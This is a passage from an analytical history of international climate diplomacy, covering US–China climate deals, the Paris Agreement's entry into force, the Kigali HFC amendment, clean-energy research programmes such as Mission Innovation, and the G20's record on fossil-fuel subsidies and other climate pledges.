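Relations between American and Chinese negotiators were bad after Copenhagen. China felt unfairly blamed for the result, and at a later meeting one of its negotiators called the United States a "preening pig". Stern tried to repair the relationship through dozens of meetings with his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. He took Xie to a baseball game in Chicago and visited Xie's home town with him. Stern believed trust made shared interests easier to find, though he did not think friendship changed a country's interests.

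Their first notable result concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. *Alongside the UNFCCC* (van Asselt, 2014) cites projections that they could eventually add the equivalent of 3.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

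In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to work with other countries to "phase down the production and consumption of HFCs" (Hart, *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2013). They also committed to using the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The pledge had no dates or quantities. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) cited a saving of about 90 billion tonnes by 2050, or around two years of world emissions at the time, but this estimate assumed a phase-down by the whole world.

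The choice of treaty was the important part. Because HFCs do not harm ozone, some governments argued that they belonged under the UN climate convention, whose Kyoto Protocol already listed them. Unlike Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol also binds developing countries, after a grace period of 10 to 15 years, and its Multilateral Fund helps pay their costs. By accepting the Montreal Protocol as a way to limit HFCs, China moved towards binding limits on itself, with outside money to help meet them.

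The pledge changed little for the United States, which had been proposing an HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol for several years, alongside Canada, Mexico and Micronesia. China had not proposed one, and many developing countries resented pressure to give up HFCs, a substitute that others had persuaded them to adopt. China might have agreed later as alternatives became cheaper, but the timing and the public commitment appear to have resulted from the talks. Stern recalled starting the talks with Xie in Beijing and finishing them by telephone over the next couple of weeks.

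Durwood Zaelke of IGSD, which had campaigned for an amendment, said the deal made a phase-down under the protocol "all but inevitable". In September the two presidents went further and agreed to support a formal negotiating group on HFCs. The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* lists the group's proposed subjects, including cost, safety, financial support and an amendment. A month later, despite this agreement between the two largest emitters, the protocol's parties failed to agree even to open formal talks, because some were still unsure what alternatives would cost and whether there would be enough of them.

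### The joint announcement of November 2014

In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what the two countries should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that Obama and Xi announce their countries' targets for the Paris conference together, a year early. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, given its ties to other developing countries, would want to be seen so close to the United States. Kerry and Stern proposed it in Beijing in February. The two governments then negotiated in secret for nine months, and each had to be satisfied that the other's target was respectable enough to announce alongside its own.

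The United States and China's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), issued in Beijing on 12 November, contains these targets:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level in 2025 | Carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 |
| Further effort | "Best efforts" to reach 28% | "Best efforts" to peak earlier |
| Energy | None | About 20% of primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |

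Both governments wrote that they "intend" to meet these targets, and neither could penalise the other for missing them. The announcement has no target for the energy intensity of China's economy, though Stern later remembered this as China's main measure. China added a carbon intensity target in the pledge it submitted to the UN in June 2015, and Stern may have confused the two documents.

China had never before agreed to a date for its emissions to peak, as the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* pointed out. In 2009 it had offered only to slow the growth of emissions relative to its economy. But China did not say how high the peak would be, so it could in principle have emitted as much as it liked until 2030.

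How much the target added depends on what China would have done without it. World Resources Institute's *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement* compared the target with projections by MIT, Tsinghua University and the International Energy Agency. If China continued its existing efforts, its emissions would level off between 2030 and 2040 at 12 to 14 billion tonnes a year. In scenarios with a peak around 2030, they reached about 10 billion. The target would therefore cut emissions by 2 to 4 billion tonnes a year, but only if China took the early measures that the modellers had assumed, such as a carbon tax from 2015. The White House, by contrast, expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of economic reforms, plans to reduce air pollution and Xi's own energy policy, all of which were under way for domestic reasons.

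The US target followed a path that Obama had already chosen. His officials stressed that it would double the pace of emission cuts, from 1.2% a year to between 2.3% and 2.8% after 2020, but the United States had already promised cuts of about 17% by 2020 and 83% by 2050. A straight line between those two figures passes through 28% in 2025, the top of the new range.

The United States was not certain to stay on that path. In 2012 its government had projected that it would miss even its 2020 target. Congress would not pass a climate law, so the administration relied on regulation under existing laws. It had proposed its Clean Power Plan for power stations in June 2014, five months before the announcement, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016. The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn likewise emphasises domestic causes: changes in the private sector and action by states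 and cities in the United States, and the government's five-year plans and national energy programmes in China.

The negotiations may still have affected the targets. Each side had to be comfortable with the other's target, which gave both a reason to avoid a weak one. But the published accounts do not identify a target that either government raised because the other asked, and domestic explanations account for most of what they promised.

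The effect on other countries is also hard to isolate. The two presidents hoped to inspire early pledges, and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the end of the Paris conference. But the EU had announced its target before the US and China announced theirs, and the UN talks had already asked countries to submit pledges by early 2015 if they were ready. The November 2014 announcement probably mattered most to governments that had used American or Chinese inaction as an excuse, because it made that excuse much weaker.

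The deal between Obama and Xi also supplied wording for the Paris Agreement. The 1992 convention speaks of countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which developing countries had long cited as a reason not to take on targets. Obama and Xi added "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase the Paris Agreement repeats, which allows a country's duties to change as it grows richer.

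### The joint statement of September 2015

Obama and Xi issued another statement in Washington in September 2015, just over nine weeks before the Paris conference. The White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) said it set out a common vision for Paris and new domestic commitments. China promised to start a national emissions trading system in 2017 and to give 20 billion yuan, then about $3.1 billion, to help other developing countries with climate change. The United States repeated the plans for its power stations that it had finalized in August.

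China was already building the trading system and had been running pilot schemes in several cities and provinces since 2013, so its promise added a firmer date. Trading in the national system did not begin until July 2021. The money for other countries was more of a break with the past, because the convention required only developed countries to provide climate finance.

Stern thinks the pivotal part of the 2015 statement was a sentence about reporting. In Copenhagen, Obama had obtained China's agreement to some international checking of its emissions, but the system that followed still had stricter rules for developed countries than for developing ones. The new sentence offered flexibility to "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". Stern took this to mean that a developing country with a capable government would have to report like everyone else.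 The sentence went into Article 13 of the Paris Agreement.

Some governments disagreed with Stern's reading. By 2018 some were again calling for two sets of reporting guidelines, and others argued that every developing country was entitled to flexibility. That December the parties adopted a single set but let each developing country decide whether it needed flexibility. The two presidents had been able to agree on their wording partly because it left open who would judge a country's capacities.

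In 2015 the United States and China still disagreed on much else. In Brookings' *Can the United States and China reboot their climate cooperation?*, Stern recalls that he and Xie were "still battling" two days before the Paris conference ended. Brookings' *Rebuilding US-Chinese cooperation on climate change* holds that cooperation between the two countries largely set the direction of global efforts before Paris. According to Darwall, Stern rejects the idea that the two countries formed a "G2" and gives other countries crucial roles. Stern had diplomatic reasons to share the credit, but the history of the net zero goal supports him. The two countries' clearest contribution to the treaty was on the treatment of developed and developing countries, the issue that had divided them most.

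Darwall more sceptically calls the result "synchronized unilateralism", in which each country does what suits it and calls the total an agreement. This description roughly fits the targets, but it fits the reporting rules less well, because China had resisted them for years and would probably not have adopted them on its own.

### Bringing the Paris Agreement into force

The Paris Agreement would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions, had joined it. It therefore needed both major emitters and many smaller ones to join.

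For this purpose the UN climate secretariat published a list of each party's share of emissions. It gave China 20.09% and the United States 17.89%, or 37.98% together. The two countries could supply more than two thirds of the required emissions but only two of the 55 required parties. The list understated China's share because it used the latest inventory China had submitted, which was for 2005. Stern puts China's actual share in 2019 at 27%.

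On 3 September 2016, the day before the G20 summit in Hangzhou, Obama and Xi formally brought their countries into the Paris Agreement together. Other countries then joined quickly.

| Date in 2016 | Parties that had joined | Official share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 September | 24 | 1.08% |
| 3 September: China and the United States join | 26 | 39.06% |
| 21 September: a UN event in New York | 60 | 47.76% |
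| 5 October: the EU and several other parties join | More than 70 | Over 56% |

The agreement took effect on 4 November, less than a year after the Paris conference. Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

The other parties accounted for 62.02% of emissions, enough to bring the agreement into force without the United States and China. Neither country was therefore an indispensable member, a country without which no group can reach the required share. But if both had stayed out, the others could have spared only 7.02 percentage points before falling below the 55% threshold. Russia alone had 7.53%, and it did not join until October 2019, so the agreement would have taken effect at least three years later than it did. If only one of the two had stayed out, the delay would probably have been a matter of months, since most other large emitters joined by the end of 2017.

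Only the speed and the joint timing were new in September. Both governments had promised in March to join the agreement that year and had signed it in April. Obama did not seek the Senate's approval, and he would almost certainly have joined before leaving office in January 2017 whatever China did. China had less reason to hurry, and American encouragement probably mattered more in its case.

Not every major emitter wanted to move this fast. At the forum's April 2016 meeting, India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, warned that an early start would leave no time to settle the agreement's procedures (IISD, 2016). He also wanted developed countries to first meet their existing obligations up to 2020. By the forum's September meeting, other governments were openly pressing for speed. IISD's *Major Economies Forum Addresses Climate and Security Finance* (2016) quotes Italy's foreign minister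 as "determined to push fast-track ratification". India joined the agreement on 2 October.

Because countries joined quickly, the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave it. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after that date, and could not leave until a year after giving notice, so the United States could not formally leave before 4 November 2020. This kept it in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term, but could not make his government carry out Obama's pledge.

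### From Sunnylands to the Kigali Amendment

The HFC talks had meanwhile moved from the two presidents to the parties to the Montreal Protocol. In November 2015 the parties agreed to work on an amendment, and on 15 October 2016 they adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda. All 197 parties had a say in the Kigali Amendment, which was more demanding than anything the forum or the two presidents had produced. It sets binding limits on HFC production and consumption, on three timetables. Each country measures its cuts against a baseline calculated from its own past use.

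| Countries | First step | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and several Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The later timetable was needed to bring in India and several very hot countries, which worried about the cost of air conditioning and whether the alternatives would work in extreme heat. Two countries negotiating alone could not have made that bargain, because they could not have known what those governments needed or accepted terms on their behalf. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs. From 2033 the parties must also stop trading HFCs with countries that have not joined. This gives members a benefit that outsiders lack, as proposals for small climate clubs had recommended, but this club is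 open to every country and nearly all belong.

The Montreal Protocol made an agreement on HFCs much easier than a comparable deal on carbon dioxide. It already had the fund, the grace periods and a history of adding chemicals one at a time. Van Asselt cites research crediting the protocol with doing more for the climate than Kyoto's first round of targets. HFCs come from a limited number of producers, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals without redesigning the whole energy system. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

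The Sunnylands understanding deserves some of the credit for the Kigali Amendment, which would have achieved little without China, a leading producer of HFCs. But the understanding was an early step, followed by more than three years of wider bargaining over money and timetables. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications, with no minimum share of emissions, and took effect in January 2019 before either the United States or China had ratified it. China ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022, after the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies had lobbied for it, partly because the coming trade ban would have closed export markets to them if the United States stayed out.

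## Technology programmes set up by the major economies, 2009–2026

At L'Aquila in July 2009, the leaders' only numerical goal was to double public spending on low-carbon research, development and demonstration by 2015. Demonstration means building early full-scale versions of a technology to see whether they work. The goal was part of a Global Partnership on technology that the leaders launched in the Major Economies Forum's *Declaration of the Leaders* (2009). Many of the same governments later started longer-lived programmes: the Clean Energy Ministerial (a yearly meeting of energy ministers), the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, and Mission Innovation, which repeated the promise to double research spending.

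### The L'Aquila partnership

Countries volunteered to lead the work on each technology. According to the White House's *Meeting the International Clean Energy and Climate Change Challenges* (2009), the United States chose energy efficiency, Germany solar power, Canada advanced vehicles, and Japan and India more efficient coal plants. China did not lead any of this work, though it later came to dominate the manufacture of solar panels and batteries.

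That December the governments published ten Technology Action Plans. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Major Economies Forum* describes them as options for government action on subjects from smart grids to marine energy, so they did not commit anyone to spend money. Global Energy Monitor's *Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate Technology Action Plan* notes that the plan for carbon capture relied heavily on an existing roadmap from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. The think tank E3G wanted institutions to carry out the plans, and its *Comments on Major Economies Forum Announcement* called for governments to increase spending much faster, doubling their energy research budgets by 2012 and quadrupling them by 2020. The major economies never adopted that schedule.

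The doubling aim was not very concrete, because the leaders gave no starting total and no share for each country. Andrew Light, an analyst quoted in the Center for American Progress' *CAP Fellow Andrew Light on the Global Partnership on Technology*, welcomed it as "the first concrete timed goal", but he took it to mean technology assistance from developed countries rather than research budgets.

The L'Aquila signatories almost certainly missed their target of doubling energy research spending by 2015. Spending by the IEA's member governments jumped in 2009 because of American stimulus money, and was below that peak in 2015. In November 2015, most of the signatories again promised to double their spending.

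### The Clean Energy Ministerial

After the action plans came out, Obama asked his energy secretary, Steven Chu, to work more closely with other energy ministers. In April 2010 the forum's participants heard that ministers would meet in Washington that July to advance the plans, according to a State Department summary reposted by eNewsUSA (2010). That meeting became the first Clean Energy Ministerial.

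By 2016 the Ministerial's members were 23 countries and the European Commission. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists all 17 members of the Major Economies Forum, plus Denmark, Finland, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The Ministerial has no joint research fund. Governments choose which initiatives to join and pay for their own part, much as they did in the Asia-Pacific Partnership. A different country hosts the ministers each year.

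The Ministerial never had an overall target for spending or emissions, so its results are hard to measure. However, governments in one of its campaigns, launched in 2017, hoped that electric vehicles would make up 30% of new vehicle sales by 2030. Electric cars passed 20% of world car sales in 2024, but mostly because of China, which had subsidised them for over a decade for its own industrial reasons.

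### Mission Innovation

Twenty countries announced Mission Innovation on 30 November 2015, as the Paris conference opened. Each would "seek to double" its public spending on clean-energy research, development and demonstration within five years. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cites a White House estimate that the 20 accounted for 80% of the world's investment in clean-energy research. Eco-Business' *20 major economies to double clean energy R&D* lists 14 of the forum's 17 members among the founders. Of the other three, the European Union joined later, but Russia and South Africa did not sign. Axios' *Energy research and development pledges are falling short* (2018) gives the joint goal as roughly $30 billion a year, which implies a starting level of about $15 billion.

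Mission Innovation did not pool this money either. Its members exchanged findings and issued joint calls for research proposals through eight "Innovation Challenges" on subjects such as carbon capture and new energy materials. They also promised to publish their spending every year, so readers can compare the members' own figures with outside statistics.

In May 2019, IISD reported that an evaluation for Mission Innovation had found members spending an extra $4.6 billion a year on clean energy research and concluded that they were on track to double their spending. But $4.6 billion was less than a third of the $15 billion increase needed, and more than half of the five-year period had passed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had campaigned for the doubling goal, found only $2.6 billion of new money in the IEA's data for 2015 to 2018.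 ITIF (2019) put the increase needed to meet the goal at $9 billion.

Estimates of how much Mission Innovation's members increased their spending range from 16% to 70%. Mission Innovation reports that annual spending rose by $5.8 billion over five years. Poponi (2026), in *Mission Innovation*, calls this a rise of 70% among the members that reported, seven of which said they had doubled their spending. Gallagher and Myslikova (2020), in *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation*, found a rise of almost 40%. The 16% figure comes from ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), but it is an average of each country's percentage change, so Chile's $13 million budget counts as much as the American budget of nearly $7 billion. Total spending in the same data rose by 27% after inflation, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion.

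None of the estimates shows a doubling, and they differ less in dollars than in percentages. ITIF's totals rose by $5.7 billion and Mission Innovation's by $5.8 billion, although the similarity is partly coincidence because the two counts cover different countries. An increase of that size is 70% of $8 billion, 39% of $15 billion and 27% of $21 billion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which existing budgets belong in the starting total.

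The records also conflict on individual countries. Mission Innovation names six members among those that doubled their spending. ITIF's figures, mainly from the IEA, show a doubling for only one of the six.

| Country that doubled, by Mission Innovation's account | Change from 2015 to 2020 in ITIF's figures |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +113% |
| Canada | +56% |
| Netherlands | +54% |
| Japan | +15% |
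| Norway | −1% |
| Chile | −52% |

Some of the gap may come from definitions, because the pledge covered government budgets and other "state-directed" investment, which could include research by state-owned companies. But the difference in definitions would have to be very large to turn Chile's 52% cut into a doubling. ITIF also complains that Mission Innovation gives no sources for its numbers. China and India did not supply the IEA with comparable data, so ITIF could not check the figures for two of the most important members.

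It is also unclear how much of the increase the pledge caused. The United States contributed $2.4 billion of the $5.7 billion in ITIF's figures, more than any other member. Yet the Trump administration had formally withdrawn the American pledge and proposed cutting clean-energy research. Congress instead raised the Energy Department's research spending by 12% in 2018, according to ITIF (2018). Members of Congress had their own reasons, such as research jobs in their states, and would probably have done much the same without Mission Innovation.

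*Energy Innovation Funding and Institutions in Major Economies* (Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for the programme. It covers eight economies, including China and India, from 2000 to 2018. Participation in Mission Innovation was associated with a sudden jump in the growth of clean-energy research spending, while competition with China was associated with a more gradual change. The pledge may have caused the jump, but governments that already planned to spend more also had the most reason to sign. The study also covers only the first three years of the pledge.

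Gallagher and Myslikova call the programme a success despite the missed target, partly because clean energy became so much cheaper. They estimate that the cost of one common type of solar panel fell by 57% between 2015 and 2020, and the cost of offshore wind power by 24%. Very little of this fall can have come from research that governments first funded after 2015, because new designs usually take more than five years to reach factories. Larger factories and earlier research are more likely causes.

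When members renewed Mission Innovation in 2021, they dropped the doubling goal and set up seven joint "Missions" with technical goals for 2030. They acknowledged an IEA estimate that the world needed at least $90 billion of public money by 2026 to demonstrate the technologies for net zero, but did not divide this sum among themselves.

### The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

Obama and Hu Jintao, then China's president, announced the Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009, a month before the Copenhagen conference. Global Energy Monitor's *Clean Energy Research Center* gives the center's planned budget as at least $150 million in public and private money over five years, half from each country. Research began in 2011 on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. In 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping extended the programme to 2020 and added work on energy and water, according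 to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *U.S. President Obama and China President Xi Jinping make Joint Announcement* (2014).

Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University, who has studied more than 400 clean-energy agreements between China and other countries, considers the Center the most ambitious of them. In an interview with Wang in *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*, she credits its success to shared control. Researchers from both countries drew up the work plan together, and each government paid for its own side, so both had a stake in the outcome. She contrasts it with a British plan to build carbon-capture plants in China that was never carried out, even after the EU joined.

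By the end of 2015, according to GAO, the Center had supported about 1,100 researchers and produced 26 patent applications and 15 commercial products, including a building sealant and energy-saving software. The US Energy Department had committed $47.5 million, compared with the roughly $103 billion that China invested in renewable energy in 2015 alone. Officials had not set targets for any of the 19 performance measures they considered most important, so GAO could not tell whether these results were good value for money.

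American companies worried that Chinese partners would take their inventions. To reassure them, the two governments required the participants in each research area to agree on a Technology Management Plan before any project started. The plan protected what each participant already owned. The owners of any invention from a joint project had to negotiate in good faith to license it to participants in the other country on non-exclusive terms, which left the owners free to license it to others as well. In at least one case, a Chinese partner wanted exclusive rights to a technology, and the American participant used the plan to obtain a non-exclusive licence, so it could still sell the technology to other companies in China.

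The rules did not make companies much more willing to share. American participants gave Chinese organisations access to inventions they already owned in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that the two countries' joint work produced very little new intellectual property. Many participants told her that the plan eased their worries, but few had tested it. Researchers shared test data more readily. Some vehicle teams exchanged battery results, which saved them months of charging and discharging batteries in the laboratory.

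American officials also told GAO that the trust built in the Center and in a related working group helped make the 2014 joint announcement possible. They were judging their own programmes, and Stern's account gives more weight to talks between senior negotiators. Regular contact between officials may well have made those talks easier, but nobody has measured the effect.

The Center continued after Trump's election in 2016, but in a weakened state. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, it did not appear to be producing new studies by December 2020. Its second five-year term ended that year, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protocol between the Department of Energy of the United States of America* now lists the founding agreement as expired.

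### Why energy ministries kept meeting

The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation have lasted much longer than the forum did at leaders' level, partly because they cost little. Members pay for their own research, so a government that loses interest does not leave a common budget short of money. Poponi describes Mission Innovation as "lean", with a secretariat for routine administration and officials from members' own ministries doing much of the work.

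It also helped that neither programme relied on the White House to call meetings. Saudi Arabia hosted Mission Innovation's ministers in 2020, while Trump was president. Energy ministers also had reasons besides climate to attend, such as promoting their countries' industries. Trump's energy secretary, Rick Perry, went to the Clean Energy Ministerial in Beijing in June 2017, days after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

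The research center had only two members, so it could not continue without both. Lewis said on the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast (*Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China*, 2023) that new US–China climate and energy agreements reached a record number under Obama and fell to zero under Trump. At a Wilson Center event, she also said that work between officials stalls when leaders stop signalling that it matters.

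Trump's return to office in 2025 put new strain, mainly financial, on the larger programmes. The US federal budget for energy research fell by 8% that year, according to the European research alliance EERA. World public spending on energy research fell by 2%, to $55 billion (IEA, *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape*, 2026). China now spends more public money on energy research than the United States or the EU (IEA, 2026). IEA members spend about 0.05% of their economic output on it, half the share they reached after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

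Mission Innovation has continued, and in February 2026 the IEA announced that it would host the secretariat. But governments' reasons for funding research have changed. Many of the policies they introduced in 2025 put technological leadership and secure supply chains first, according to Down To Earth's *IEA State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). A government with those priorities may fund research but not want to share it with China or the United States.

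### Sharing technologies and competing over them

The case for starting with technology is that it gives countries less to disagree about. Countries can free-ride on each other's emission cuts, but a country that pays for research may gain cheaper energy and new products to sell, even if no other country does anything. Knowledge also does not run out when more people use it. *Climate change mitigation* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on climate clubs, cites economists who found that linking climate agreements to joint research could help keep countries in them, because only members would get the results.

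The economist Scott Barrett doubted that members would keep the results to themselves, because a group that invents a cheaper way to cut emissions wants outsiders to use it. He pointed out that the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to cooperate on research but does not encourage them to withhold the findings from other countries.

Hovi and colleagues argue that a group's own members have a reason to stop sharing once basic research has produced something close to a product, because low-carbon technologies can be central to their exports. A single large country or company could also develop most of these technologies by itself, so joint research is left with projects that are too expensive or too uncertain for anyone to attempt alone.

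The US–China center's experience fits this objection well. Participants working on coal were open to joint demonstration projects and had shared inventions or might do so. But both vehicle companies that GAO asked about intellectual property refused to share theirs in any joint research. Lewis finds little US–China cooperation on batteries and electric vehicles, where the two countries compete hardest.

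China and Brazil cooperated more easily because each needed something the other had. Chinese researchers had developed a biofuel technology but considered China a poor place to commercialise it, while Brazil had a large biofuel industry. The two sides adapted Brazilian plants together, patented the result and used it in both countries.

Competition has still helped the climate a good deal. Meckling and colleagues found that it was associated with higher research spending, and cheap products can spread a technology even when its makers keep their methods secret. The IEA reports that the cost of solar capacity fell by 76% between 2015 and 2025, while annual installations rose from 55 to 580 gigawatts. Most of the panels were made in China, and countries in Africa and South-East Asia could buy them without waiting for governments to share patents.

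## The G20's climate promises and what became of them, 2009–2026

The G20's best-known climate promise, to phase out fossil fuel subsidies, is harder to keep than a promise to spend more on research, because it means taking money away from drivers, households and energy companies.

### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government took it over in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Its members were 19 countries and the European Union until the African Union joined in 2023. *Rising Powers in Global Climate Governance* (Happaerts and Bruyninckx, 2013) puts the original members' share at 90% of world economic output, 80% of trade and two thirds of the population. All 17 members of the Major Economies Forum belong to the G20, along with Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

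The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and proposes the agenda, normally with help from the previous and next hosts in an arrangement called the troika. The leaders' representatives, or "sherpas", draft a declaration, which the leaders adopt by consensus. No member has a legal duty to carry it out.

The G20 was an obvious place to try Naím's idea because it had about as many members as he wanted for climate. It already existed, so governments did not have to set up a new group. It also brought in finance ministries, which have more control over subsidies and foreign lending than the environment ministries that often handle climate talks.

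The leaders discussed climate often but promised little. In the declarations of the first six summits, Happaerts and Bruyninckx found 28 paragraphs with climate commitments, of which 21 endorsed or requested work by other institutions. Only one of the 28 contained a concrete, measurable commitment, the leaders' promise on fossil fuel subsidies in Pittsburgh in September 2009.

### Fossil fuel subsidies

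In Pittsburgh the leaders promised to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" while supporting the poorest. They argued that such subsidies encourage waste and hold back investment in clean energy, and they cited an OECD and IEA finding that ending fossil fuel subsidies by 2020 would lower world emissions in 2050 by 10% (Shaw 2010, *G20 Leaders' Conclusions on Energy, 2008-09*).

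The leaders did not say when the medium term would end, what counted as a subsidy or which subsidies were inefficient. IISD's *G-20 leaders announce fossil-fuel subsidy phase-out, though details lacking* pointed out the gaps soon after the summit. LSE calls "inefficient" an ambiguous loophole and notes that only the G7 ever set a deadline (2025).

How much a country appears to subsidise fossil fuels depends heavily on the definition of a subsidy. The IEA mainly measures the gap between what consumers pay for fuel and what it would cost at world prices. The OECD lists individual measures, including tax breaks for producers. A country that taxes petrol heavily but gives oil companies tax relief may have no subsidies by the IEA's method and several by the OECD's. For years, British governments used a definition like the IEA's to maintain that they had no subsidies.

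The leaders asked their ministers to bring strategies and timelines to the next summit. According to the White House, a working group of experts from all the members began reviewing their own countries' programmes in January 2010. Each government therefore decided which of its subsidies were inefficient.

Some members later volunteered for peer reviews. Each government wrote a report on its own subsidies, and officials from other countries and international organisations questioned it and published their comments, but they could not require reforms. IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025) names the United States, China, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Indonesia among the countries that took part. The American review listed tax breaks for oil and gas producers that Obama had already asked Congress to repeal, without success, and it gave him no new means of getting them repealed.

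Subsidy totals have followed fuel prices much more closely than the promise. The IEA estimated the world's consumer subsidies at $312 billion in 2009. Its estimate was over $1 trillion for 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, and about $620 billion for 2023. IISD estimated the G20's subsidies at about $1 trillion in 2022, more than four times the 2021 amount, according to IET, a British engineering institution. The G20's total fell to $794 billion in 2023. Emerging economies nearly halved their subsidies that year, while advanced economies increased theirs by almost 15%.

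The total can rise even if no government introduces a new subsidy. If a government holds the price of petrol steady while the world price rises, the gap between the two grows, and the total grows with it. But many governments, especially in Europe, also introduced new price caps and rebates in 2022. Ipek Gençsü of ODI, a British think tank, told Dialogue Earth that year that the "medium term" had arrived and the G20 had failed to deliver. She thought the official figures were probably too low, because governments reported their own spending.

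Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. IISD cites research which found that five G20 countries could end between 30% and 55% of their subsidy measures immediately with little disruption. A newer coalition asks its 17 members to publish a list of their subsidies and a plan for ending them. By late 2025, seven had published or updated a list. Only three members (Canada, France and the United Kingdom) are G20 countries, so the coalition's stricter terms do not apply to most of the largest subsidisers.

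### Coal plants abroad

At the Rome summit in October 2021, the leaders promised that by the end of that year they would stop providing public money for new "unabated" coal power plants in other countries, meaning plants without technology to capture their carbon dioxide. This promise was much clearer than the one on subsidies.

The promise was also narrow. Private lenders could still finance coal plants, and so could public lenders if the plants captured their emissions, according to Power Technology. S&P Global (2021) reported that the leaders set no deadline for closing coal plants in their own countries.

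The main public funders of foreign coal plants had already decided to stop before the G20 made its promise in Rome. South Korea announced an end to its public finance for these plants in April 2021, and Japan agreed to do the same with the rest of the G7 in June. In September Xi Jinping made a similar pledge for China, which S&P Global expected to affect at least 54 gigawatts of planned capacity. In Rome, the G20 put these decisions into one text and extended them to members that had not made any.

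Most of the evidence since then is encouraging. In June 2022 Japan dropped support for two coal projects, Matarbari II in Bangladesh and Indramayu in Indonesia. It cited the trend of international discussions for Matarbari II and Indonesia's own decision not to proceed for Indramayu. IISD reports that the members of the Clean Energy Transition Partnership, including six G20 countries, had cut their public finance for all fossil fuels abroad by up to 78% by 2024. That partnership has its own, broader pledge, so only part of the cut can be credited to the G20. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept building coal plants to power metal smelters in Indonesia, and the Rome promise does not cover such plants if they are privately financed.

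### Renewable power

In New Delhi in September 2023, the leaders agreed to "pursue and encourage efforts to triple renewable energy capacity globally" by 2030. Their energy ministers had failed to agree on this goal in July, according to National Herald's *G20 aims to triple renewable energy capacity; no mention of fossil-fuel phase-out*. The leaders reached agreement partly by asking less of their countries. They would pursue the goal "through existing targets and policies" and "in line with national circumstances", so no member had to adopt a new policy.

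The leaders also acknowledged that the necessary energy systems would be expensive to develop. The report they cited, co-written by IRENA (2023), the intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, put the cost at over $4 trillion a year, but the leaders did not divide this sum among themselves. Down To Earth's *Most climate & energy targets mentioned were reiterations of goals laid out* rated the renewables goal as the summit's most promising climate result. It gave little credit to the other climate targets, most of which repeated goals from the UN talks and elsewhere.

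The world has since added renewable power at record speed, but not quite fast enough to meet the target. In October 2025 the IEA expected capacity in 2030 to be about 2.6 times its 2022 level. China installs more than half of the new capacity each year, mainly because of its own industrial and energy policy, and would probably have done so without the New Delhi text.

### What the compliance scores measure

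Since 2009, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked whether members keep a selection of their promises. Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for doing the opposite (Raina and Batra 2024, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*). The group reports an average score of *S* as 50 × (*S* + 1) per cent. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that members did half of what they promised, because the result would be 50% if all of them started work and none finished.

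On this scale the G20 looks fairly reliable. Global Solutions Initiative gives the 29 climate commitments the group had assessed by about 2018 an average score of 69%, and finds a slight rise over time. The group's own researchers have been less positive. Kirton, Warren and Koch (2017), in *Improving G20 Compliance to Control Climate Change*, described climate compliance as "low and flat". When they checked the 2016 summit's commitments halfway through the year, the subsidy promise came last. Kirton (2023), in *Creating Climate and Clean Energy Finance*, counted 134 climate commitments since 2008, including 33 on finance, and judged that members had complied poorly with the finance commitments.

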